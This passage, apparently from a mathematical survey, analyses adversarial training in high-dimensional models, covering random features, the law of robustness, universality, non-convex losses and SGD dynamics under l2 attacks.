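To prove the equivalence, Hassani and Javanmard replace the true features with Gaussian ones for one training example at a time. All $n$ replacements together change the minimum of the training loss by a vanishing amount. Equal minima do not guarantee equal test errors, so they add small multiples of $\|a\|_2^2$ and $\|w-\theta_0/\sqrt d\|_2^2$ to the loss. They can then find the values of these two quantities at the solution from how the minimum changes. Hu and Lu's earlier proof for training without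 an attacker required a smooth, odd activation, and the ReLU is neither.

We must calculate the gradient before replacing the remainders with the noise $u$, because the remainders change when the attacker moves $x$ but $u$ does not. Calculating it after the replacement would give $A=\|w\|_2$ and miss the term $\tfrac14\|a\|_2^2$.

The standard risk of the model is

$$R^2=\sigma^2+\Big\|w-\tfrac{\theta_0}{\sqrt d}\Big\|_2^2+\mu^2\|a\|_2^2 .$$

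The robust risk follows from the earlier formula for linear regression, with $A$ in place of $\sqrt q$. Increasing $\|a\|_2^2$ by 1 adds 0.091 to the standard risk, through the nonlinear remainders, and 0.25 to the squared gradient.

### Correlated features

The equivalent features are Gaussian, so the convex Gaussian min-max theorem applies, but they are correlated because they all depend on the same input. Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* that, because of this correlation, the theorem's simplified problem usually still contains an optimization over all the weights that does not split into separate coordinates. Ridge penalties are an exception because they are rotationally symmetric. For other penalties, without an attacker, Bosch and colleagues apply the theorem repeatedly to reach an optimization over four scalars.

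An $\ell_2$ attack also has enough symmetry for an exact analysis. The feature covariance is $\tfrac14WW^\top+\mu^2I$, and $A^2$ equals $\tfrac14a^\top(WW^\top+I)a$, so the covariance and the quadratic form are both diagonal in the eigenbasis of $WW^\top$. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in the high-dimensional limit. Hassani and Javanmard use this law to obtain a min-max problem over five scalars, whose solution gives the robust risk.

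### When more features raise the robust risk

Hassani and Javanmard use the same budget $\varepsilon$ in training and testing. Without an attacker, they find the usual double descent, with a peak at $N=n$ and the lowest risk at infinite width. Adversarial training changes the risk curves.

| Sample ratio | Noise variance | Budget | Robust risk as $N/n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | up to 0.5 | lowest at a finite $N/n>1$, then rises |
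| 3 | 0.5 | up to 0.05 | lowest at a finite $N/n>1$, then rises |
| 3 | all three plotted levels | 1 or more | rises to a peak at $N/n>1$, then falls, but never below the risk of predicting zero |

With more data, additional features start to increase the risk at a smaller ratio $N/n$ of features to samples. For a weak attack ($\varepsilon=0.1$) at one noise level, the risk rose over the entire plotted range when the number of samples per input dimension, $\alpha$, was 100 or 1,000. At another noise level, the lowest risk occurred at $N<n$ for every $\alpha$ of at least 10. When $\alpha=100$, a model with $N/n=0.1$ already has ten features per input dimension, enough to represent most of a linear teacher, so more features can help only a little.

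### Why the useful part of the model disappears

When $N>n$, ordinary training finds the exact fit with the smallest $\|a\|_2$. As in linear regression, adversarial training with a small budget favors an exact fit, but here it is the fit with the smallest $A$.

In a very wide model these two choices lead to different predictions. The model can fit the labels partly through the linear weights $w$ and partly through the nonlinear remainders. Producing $w$ requires $\|a\|_2^2$ of about $4\|w\|_2^2\,d/N$, and fitting what is left requires about $\sum_i(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle)^2/(\mu^2N)$. Since $4\mu^2=1-2/\pi\approx0.36$, minimizing $\|a\|_2^2$ or $A^2$ amounts to minimizing

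$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)^2+0.36\,d\,\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)^2+0.36\,N\,\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

respectively. Both are ridge regression, but the penalty in the adversarial case grows with the number of features.

The growth comes from the term $\|w\|_2^2$ in $A^2$. A wider model can produce a given $w$ with smaller and smaller output weights, but an attacker can exploit $w$ just as much. Memorizing the labels through the nonlinear remainders adds almost nothing to $A$. As $N/n\to\infty$, adversarial training therefore removes the linear part, which is the only part that predicts new labels. The nonlinear part fits the training points and contributes almost nothing elsewhere, so both the standard and the robust risk approach $1+\sigma^2$, the risk of always predicting zero.

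The next table shows the standard risk of the two exact fits for $\alpha=3$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, calculated from the equivalent linear model.

| $N/n$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, budget close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| $\infty$ | 0.69 | 1.50 |

The last column falls and then rises, like Hassani and Javanmard's curves for small positive budgets. It also shows that a tiny budget is not equivalent to no budget in a wide model trained to convergence. Hassani and Javanmard used a very small positive budget for their non-adversarial curve, so it should differ from ordinary training at large widths.

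The training objective, rather than width alone, causes the damage. Against a test attack of 0.1, the infinitely wide model has a robust risk of about 0.82 after ordinary training and 1.50 after adversarial training. Against an attack of 0.5, ordinary training gives a robust risk of about 1.54, slightly worse than predicting zero.

### Losing to the zero predictor

For budgets of 1 or more, the trained model never beats the zero predictor, which Hassani and Javanmard call somewhat surprising. Such budgets are large, since an attack with $\varepsilon=1$ can shift the teacher's output by one standard deviation. Comparing the training loss with the true robust risk near $a=0$ explains most of the result.

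Let $k$ be the largest possible value of $\langle w,\theta_0\rangle^2/(dA^2)$, which measures how well the model can align with the teacher for a given gradient length. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives

$$k=\frac{\psi+2-\sqrt{\psi^2+4}}{2},$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as features are added. No choice of output weights has a lower robust risk than zero when

$$\varepsilon^2\ge\frac\pi2\,\frac{k}{1+\sigma^2},$$

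but adversarial training returns zero only when

$$\varepsilon^2\ge\frac\pi2\left[\frac{k}{1+\sigma^2}+\frac{k+0.36\,(\psi-k)}{\alpha}\right].$$

The extra term comes from chance correlations between the labels and the features in a finite training set. It grows roughly in proportion to $N/n$ because each added feature introduces another chance correlation. For $\alpha=3$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the two thresholds are as follows.

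| $N/n$ | Zero is most robust above | Training returns zero above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 3.57 |

For budgets between the two thresholds, training produces a model that is less robust than predicting zero. With $\varepsilon=1$, this happens from $N/n\approx0.5$ to $N/n\approx7$. At larger widths some models beat predicting zero, but even the best linear predictor does so by less than 0.1%. With $\varepsilon=2$, the trained weights stay at zero until $N/n\approx4.8$, which fits the observation that the peak moves to larger widths as the attack grows. Above a budget of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$, no random features model of this type beats predicting zero, even without label noise.

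### The law of robustness

Another line of work concludes that robustness requires many parameters. Hassani and Javanmard cite Bubeck and Sellke's *A universal law of robustness via isoperimetry* (2021) and an earlier paper on two-layer networks by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. They report that when the inputs lie on the unit sphere, a model with $N$ parameters that fits its training data exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{nd/N}$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the output changes with the input. For inputs of length about $\sqrt d$, as in the random features model, the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/N}$, so an exact fit can be smooth only if $N$ is large compared with $n$.

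The wide, adversarially trained model is consistent with this law. It can fit every label with $w=0$, and comparing losses shows that its gradient at a typical input satisfies

$$A^2\le\frac{n\,(1+\sigma^2)}{0.36\,(N-n-d)} ,$$

which has the same order, $n/N$, as the square of the law's lower bound. With $\alpha=3$, $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $N=100n$, the gradient length is at most about 0.2, compared with 1 for the teacher. Ordinary training does not reach this smoothness, since $A$ stays near 0.95 even at infinite width.

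A smooth fit can still be inaccurate. The law concerns how fast the output changes, whereas robust risk also depends on the errors on new inputs. As width grows, the adversarially trained model becomes smoother because it approaches a constant function, and its robust risk approaches that of predicting zero.

The law also applies only to models that fit the training data. Hassani and Javanmard argue that an exact fit may be undesirable when a model must be accurate throughout a neighborhood of each input. A model with few parameters can have a small Lipschitz constant if it does not fit the training data exactly. The law therefore gives a necessary condition for smooth interpolation, but it does not imply that adding parameters lowers robust risk.

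### Attacks on features and attacks on inputs

Classification results published at ICML in 2026 suggest that width does less harm. In the latent variable model of *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, where the student sees $p$ noisy features of $d$ hidden variables, the ordinary robust error hardly rose with $p/n$. Without an attacker, training this model is equivalent to training a random features model. The curves for different widths cross as the amount of data changes, so no single width is best for every sample ratio.

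The latent variable setup differs from that of Hassani and Javanmard in ways that favor wide models. During training, the attacker perturbs the features, so the largest change it can make to the student's output is proportional to the norm of the student's weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes this norm rather than $A$, and does not single out the linear part. Ordinary training of random features minimizes the same norm. The training budget and a ridge penalty are also tuned, whereas Hassani and Javanmard match the training budget to the test budget and use no ridge penalty in the limit.

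At test time, the attacker perturbs the hidden variables while the feature noise stays fixed. When $p>d$, the student's weights in $p-d$ directions affect its output but don't increase how far the attacker can shift it. In a real random features network, the nonlinear remainders change with the input, and all the output weights contribute to the term $\tfrac14\|a\|_2^2$ in $A^2$. Equivalence on clean data therefore does not guarantee the same robust error.

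## Non-Gaussian data, non-convex losses and training dynamics

The exact formulas assume Gaussian inputs, a convex training problem and training that reaches the minimizer. Neural networks trained on real data satisfy none of these assumptions.

### Universality

A limiting error is universal if it depends on the input distribution only through its mean and covariance. Formulas derived for Gaussian inputs then also apply to non-Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* cites universality as a motivation for its Gaussian model.

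The central limit theorem explains part of this, because a linear prediction on a new input is a sum over many coordinates and is close to Gaussian if no coordinate dominates. The argument fails for training inputs because the trained weights depend on them. In the regression example with $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.5$, about 8% of the training residuals were exactly zero, which could not happen if the residuals were Gaussian. A proof of universality therefore has to deal with the training problem itself.

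Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, gave such a proof for training without an attacker. They replaced the feature vectors with Gaussian ones one example at a time, as Hassani and Javanmard later did. To control each replacement, Hu and Lu bounded how far the minimizer moves, which requires a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. Their theorem does not cover ReLU features, but in simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, these already matched the Gaussian predictions closely.

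Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed the need for convexity. They connect the data matrix $X$ to a Gaussian matrix $G$ by the path $\sin(t)X+\cos(t)G$ and bound the change in the minimum training loss along it, without tracking the minimizer. The inputs must be sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The loss can be any Lipschitz function of the predictions, and some faster-growing losses are allowed. Under additional conditions, the test error is also universal. Saeed, Montanari and two co-authors later extended the result to maximum-margin classifiers, which separate the training data without minimizing an average loss.

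### When universality fails

Universality also requires the minimizer's predictions on new inputs to be approximately Gaussian. If the inputs have independent coordinates and the weight vector has bounded length, it is enough for the vector to be delocalized, meaning that its largest weight goes to zero as the dimension grows.

Saeed and Montanari give two examples in which the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance but universality fails:

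- Each input has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $\pm\sqrt d$, and every weight must be $\pm1/\sqrt d$. All predictions are then $\pm1$, and their average absolute value is 1. With Gaussian inputs, some allowed weight vector brings this average down to about 0.80 or less.
- The coordinates are independent and equal to $\pm1$, the weights have length one, and the loss is zero only for predictions of exactly $\pm1$. Putting all the weight on one coordinate gives zero loss. With Gaussian inputs and enough data, the minimum loss stays above a positive constant.

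The inputs in the first example have strongly dependent coordinates, but the second example shows that independence is not enough.

Robust error can fail to be universal in the same way. Suppose the label is the sign of the first coordinate, the student uses only that coordinate, and an $\ell_2$ attacker has a budget of 0.3. With Gaussian inputs, the attacker succeeds on the 23.6% of points whose first coordinate is within 0.3 of zero. If the coordinates are $\pm1$, no point is that close to the boundary and the robust error is zero. If the teacher and student instead spread their weight equally over all coordinates, the robust error tends to 23.6% for both distributions as the dimension grows.

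Replacing a two-class Gaussian mixture with a single Gaussian of the same covariance would lose the class structure, because the inputs form two overlapping bell curves when projected onto the line through the class centers. Multiplying each input by its label solves this by giving the data a single center, and universality can then apply to the noise around it.

### Universality under attack

Taheri and colleagues describe the Gaussian assumption as crucial to their proofs, but their simulations suggest that their results also hold for sub-Gaussian data. The example with a single informative coordinate shows that this cannot be true for every teacher.

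Saeed and Montanari's theorem does not apply directly to an adversarial loss, because the loss on each example depends on the norm of the weights as well as on the prediction. Fixing the attacker's shift and minimizing over it afterwards avoids this problem, as it did for message passing. The theorem can then apply for each fixed shift, provided the loss meets its conditions and the minimizers are delocalized. This argument is only a sketch, but Hassani and Javanmard proved universality for an adversarial loss in their random features model.

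To find the test error, Hu and Lu add small multiples of two quantities to the training loss, as Hassani and Javanmard do. For isotropic inputs, this gives the order parameters $q$ and $m$, but calculating the test error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack also requires the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.

One can add a small multiple of the $\ell_1$ norm to the training loss in the same way. The norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so it does not satisfy Hu and Lu's smoothness condition, but it satisfies Saeed and Montanari's weaker condition because moving $\theta$ by a distance $r$ changes $\|\theta\|_1/\sqrt d$ by at most $r$. The minimum must still be differentiable in the added multiple.

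Delocalization is a more serious restriction for $\ell_\infty$ attacks because training against them favors sparse weights. If the teacher has many weights of similar size, a fixed fraction of the student's weights typically stays nonzero and no single weight dominates. For a teacher with weights $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, the first few weights remain large in any dimension, and the errors can depend on the exact distribution of the corresponding coordinates.

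### Replica symmetry breaking

Non-convex losses are useful in practice when a few labels are badly wrong. Those labels can dominate the fit under squared loss, while a loss that levels off for large residuals, and is therefore non-convex, limits their influence.

The replica method uses several copies of a model trained on the same data. Replica symmetry is the assumption that every pair of distinct copies has the same overlap. This is reasonable for a convex problem with a unique minimizer, because all the copies end up close to it. A non-convex problem can have many nearly optimal weight vectors that are far apart. Two copies might be near the same one or different ones, so their overlap can take several values. This is called replica symmetry breaking, and the equations then need a distribution of overlaps instead of the single number $q$.

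Gaussian comparison also gives only a lower bound on the minimum training loss when the problem is non-convex. The method first writes the training loss as a maximum over auxiliary variables, which turns training into a min-max problem. Gordon's inequality then shows that the minimum training loss is, with high probability, at least about as large as the value of the simpler problem. The matching upper bound requires exchanging the minimum over the weights with the maximum over the auxiliary variables and applying the inequality again. This exchange leaves the value of a convex problem unchanged but can lower the value of a non-convex one, and an upper bound on the exchanged problem then does not bound the original. The true training loss may therefore be higher than the formula predicts, and the predicted order parameters may be wrong.

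### A proof for non-convex losses

Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, prove the replica-symmetric formula for a class of non-convex problems. They keep Gordon's inequality as the lower bound and use message passing to construct weights that attain it:

1. They solve the scalar equations for the order parameters.
2. They start message passing from a mixture of the teacher and independent noise that has the predicted $m$ and $q$.
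3. They show that the iteration converges and that its training loss approaches the lower bound.

The algorithm's starting point depends on the teacher, which a learner does not know, so the algorithm is a tool for the proof. The theorem describes the global minimizers but does not guarantee that gradient descent finds one.

Convergence depends on the replicon condition, which physicists use to check whether replica symmetry is stable. With a ridge penalty and the notation of the message passing section, it is

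$$\alpha\,V^2\;\mathbb E\big[(\partial_\omega f)^2\big]<1 ,$$

where $f$ is the pull of a training example and $V$ is the variance parameter in the proximal operator. For ordinary least squares, the left side is $1/\alpha$, the factor by which each round of message passing reduces the error. The published condition appears to lack a factor of $1/\hat V^2$. Without it, least squares would fail the test above $\alpha\approx2.6$, even though it is convex.

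A convex loss with a positive ridge penalty always satisfies the replicon condition. The slope of its proximal operator is between 0 and 1, so $|\partial_\omega f|\le1/V$. The left side of the condition is then at most $\alpha V\,\mathbb E|\partial_\omega f|=V\hat V=\hat V/(\lambda+\hat V)$, which is less than one. If a loss has negative curvature $-c$ at some prediction, the slope there is $1/(1-Vc)$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches $1/V$, so the condition can fail. For even stronger negative curvature, the proximal operator jumps, which violates the theorem's regularity assumption. The replica-symmetric formula can therefore still hold for mildly non-convex losses, but it is wrong when the replicon condition fails.

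The theorem covers isotropic Gaussian inputs and penalties that apply to each weight separately. In one application with outliers in the labels and tuned penalties, the non-convex Tukey loss, which is nearly flat for large residuals, gave a more accurate estimate of the teacher than squared loss or the convex Huber loss.

Vilucchio and colleagues do not study adversarial training, but their theorem allows the length of the weights to be held fixed. An $\ell_2$ attacker's shift depends only on this length, so for each fixed value of $q$ the adversarial loss is an ordinary loss, and the theorem could give its minimum. Minimizing over $q$ would complete the calculation, but this requires convergence for all values of $q$ at once, and the theorem proves it for only one value at a time.

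### Why multilayer networks are harder

For a linear model, an attacker can only shift the prediction up or down by a known amount. In a two-layer network with $K$ hidden units and first-layer weights given by the rows of $W$, a perturbation $\delta$ jointly changes the inputs to all the units by $W\delta$. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, the possible changes form an ellipsoid in $K$ dimensions. The attacker has to maximize the loss over this ellipsoid, where the network's output is generally neither convex nor concave.

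A full gradient step is not always the best attack, even on a network of two ReLU units that computes the absolute value $|u|$ of a projection $u=\langle w,x\rangle$, with $w$ of length one. If $u=0.1$ and an attacker with budget 0.3 wants to lower the output, the best attack moves $u$ to zero, which uses a third of the budget. A full gradient step overshoots to $u=-0.2$ and raises the output to 0.2. This case still has a simple solution, but with many units the best attack depends on which of them the perturbation switches on or off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units $K$. Practitioners approximate the worst perturbation with several gradient steps, so training does not minimize the exact worst-case loss.

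The random features model avoids this problem because its random first-layer weights keep the network almost linear over the range of perturbations the attacker can make. Training the first layer can align many units with the same useful direction. A single perturbation can then shift all their inputs by order one and push many of them across the kink of the ReLU.

If $K$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the worst-case loss still depends on only a few numbers: the inputs to the $K$ units, the second-layer weights and the inner products between the rows of $W$. So one could in principle compute it numerically inside the saddle-point equations. But the training problem is not convex in $W$, so replica symmetry may fail. If $K$ grows with $d$, the attacker's problem is also high-dimensional.

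### Stochastic gradient descent under attack

Saddle-point equations describe the minimizer of the training loss but not the path an algorithm takes to it. Fabrizzio Sabelli's *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (July 2026) studies one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example and never reuses an example. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians whose covariances can be anisotropic but must have the same eigenvectors. The framework covers least squares and logistic regression.

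For least squares it is convenient to give the weights a length of order one, so that the prediction is $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ and $q=\|\theta\|_2^2$. Let $r_k=y_k-\langle\theta_k,x_k\rangle$ be the residual on a new example. Each step solves the attacker's problem exactly and then updates

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{\eta}{d}\,\big(|r_k|+\varepsilon_t\|\theta_k\|_2\big)\Big(\mathrm{sign}(r_k)\,x_k-\varepsilon_t\frac{\theta_k}{\|\theta_k\|_2}\Big),$$

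where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The number of examples used so far per input dimension, $t=k/d$, serves as the time variable. As $d$ grows, the standard and robust risks follow a deterministic curve. Sabelli proves that over any fixed time the deviation is at most a constant times $d^{-a}$, for any $a<\tfrac12$, as long as the weights stay bounded and the training loss stays differentiable.

In general, the curve comes from a system of differential equations with one group for each eigenvector of the covariance. For a single class with isotropic inputs, the system reduces to two equations:

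$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\eta\,\big[A(\rho-m)-Bm\big],\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2\eta\,\big[A(m-q)-Bq\big]+\eta^2S ,$$

$$A=1+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon_t u,\qquad B=\varepsilon_t^2+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\varepsilon_t}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt q}{R}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the standard risk and $S$ is the robust risk at the training budget. The terms with a factor $\eta$ describe the average step, and $\eta^2S$ comes from the randomness of individual examples.

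The average step is the same as for least squares with learning rate $\eta A$ and ridge penalty $B/A$. Both change during training and depend on the weights only through $u$, the ratio of the weights' length to the typical residual. When $u$ is small, the ridge penalty is strong and the learning rate is close to $\eta$. As the fit improves and $u$ grows, the learning rate rises and the penalty weakens.

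The equivalence is approximate because the noise terms differ. Least squares with the adapted learning rate has noise term $\eta^2A^2R^2$, which is smaller than $\eta^2S$ by $\eta^2\varepsilon_t^2q(1-2/\pi)$. Sabelli proves that the two risk curves differ by at most order $\varepsilon_t^2$ over a fixed time, as long as the risks and squared lengths stay between positive bounds.

### Why no constant learning rate is safe

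Without label noise, the residuals in ordinary least squares are zero at the teacher's weights, so the updates stop there. Any constant learning rate below $2d/\mathrm{Tr}(C)$, where $C$ is the input covariance, brings the weights steadily closer to the teacher's. For isotropic inputs, this upper bound is 2.

Under attack, the factor $|r_k|+\varepsilon_t\|\theta_k\|_2$ does not vanish at the minimizer of the robust risk, so individual examples still move the weights there even though the average step is zero. With isotropic inputs, the squared distance from the minimizer therefore grows at a rate of $\eta^2S$ if SGD starts there. For every constant learning rate, there are points near the minimizer from which SGD moves away on average, so Sabelli concludes that none guarantees monotone descent towards the minimizer, even without label noise. Ordinary least squares has the same problem when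 the labels are noisy.

Sabelli also studies two idealized schedules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the minimizer as fast as possible, while exact line search reduces the robust risk as fast as possible. Both require information that a learner does not have, such as the teacher. They perform similarly when the inputs have nearly equal variance in all directions, but when the variances differ widely, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak schedule. A strong attack reduces this difference because it increases the effective ridge penalty.

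### Where training settles

With a constant learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating, but $m$ and $q$ can settle. Setting both derivatives to zero gives a fixed-point equation for $u$. Write $\lambda=B/A$ for the effective ridge penalty and $G=S/R^2=1+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon_tu+\varepsilon_t^2u^2$. For isotropic inputs,

$$u^2=\frac{(1-h)\,\rho}{\sigma^2(1+\lambda)^2+\rho\lambda^2}+h,\qquad h=\frac{\eta\,G}{2(A+B)} .$$

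A valid solution must have $h<1$. The limiting standard risk is

$$R^2=\frac{1}{1-h}\Big[\sigma^2+\rho\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2\Big],$$

and the robust risk is $G$ times this. The bracket is the risk of a shrunken teacher, and the factor $1/(1-h)$ is the cost of fluctuations. Sabelli derives the equation for general covariances without label noise and proves that its solution is unique under a condition on the budget. The derivation assumes that $u$ converges, which the paper supports with simulations but does not prove.

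The following table continues the regression example with $\sigma^2=\rho=1$ and training and test budgets of 0.5. The SGD values come from solving the equations above, and the run that stops at $t=2$ starts with weights near zero.

| Trained model | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizer of the robust risk (unlimited data) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Minimizer of the training loss, $\alpha=2$ | 1.42 | 2.31 |
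| SGD, $\eta=0.5$, stopped at $t=2$ | 1.54 | 2.34 |
| SGD, $\eta=0.5$, long run | 1.44 | 2.36 |
| SGD, $\eta=0.1$, long run | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| SGD, $\eta=1$, long run | 2.00 | 3.59 |

After two examples per weight, SGD with $\eta=0.5$ is almost as robust as the exact minimizer on the same amount of data, but less accurate. More data then improves its accuracy but not its robustness, because the learning rate sets the size of the fluctuations in the weights. In the long run, these fluctuations make up about 44% of the weights' squared length. The average of the weights tends to a ridge regression solution, which here is the teacher multiplied by 0.60.

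As $\eta$ goes to zero, the long-run solution approaches the minimizer of the population robust risk, not the minimizer for any finite training set, because one-pass SGD uses a new example at every step. Without label noise, this limit reproduces the thresholds found earlier for isotropic regression.

The saddle-point equations describe a model that can fit some training examples exactly and whose standard risk can peak near the interpolation threshold. In one-pass SGD, by contrast, every residual comes from an example that has not yet influenced the weights, so nothing special happens when $t$ passes one. Neither set of equations covers the intermediate case, in which training makes several passes over the same data and stops early.
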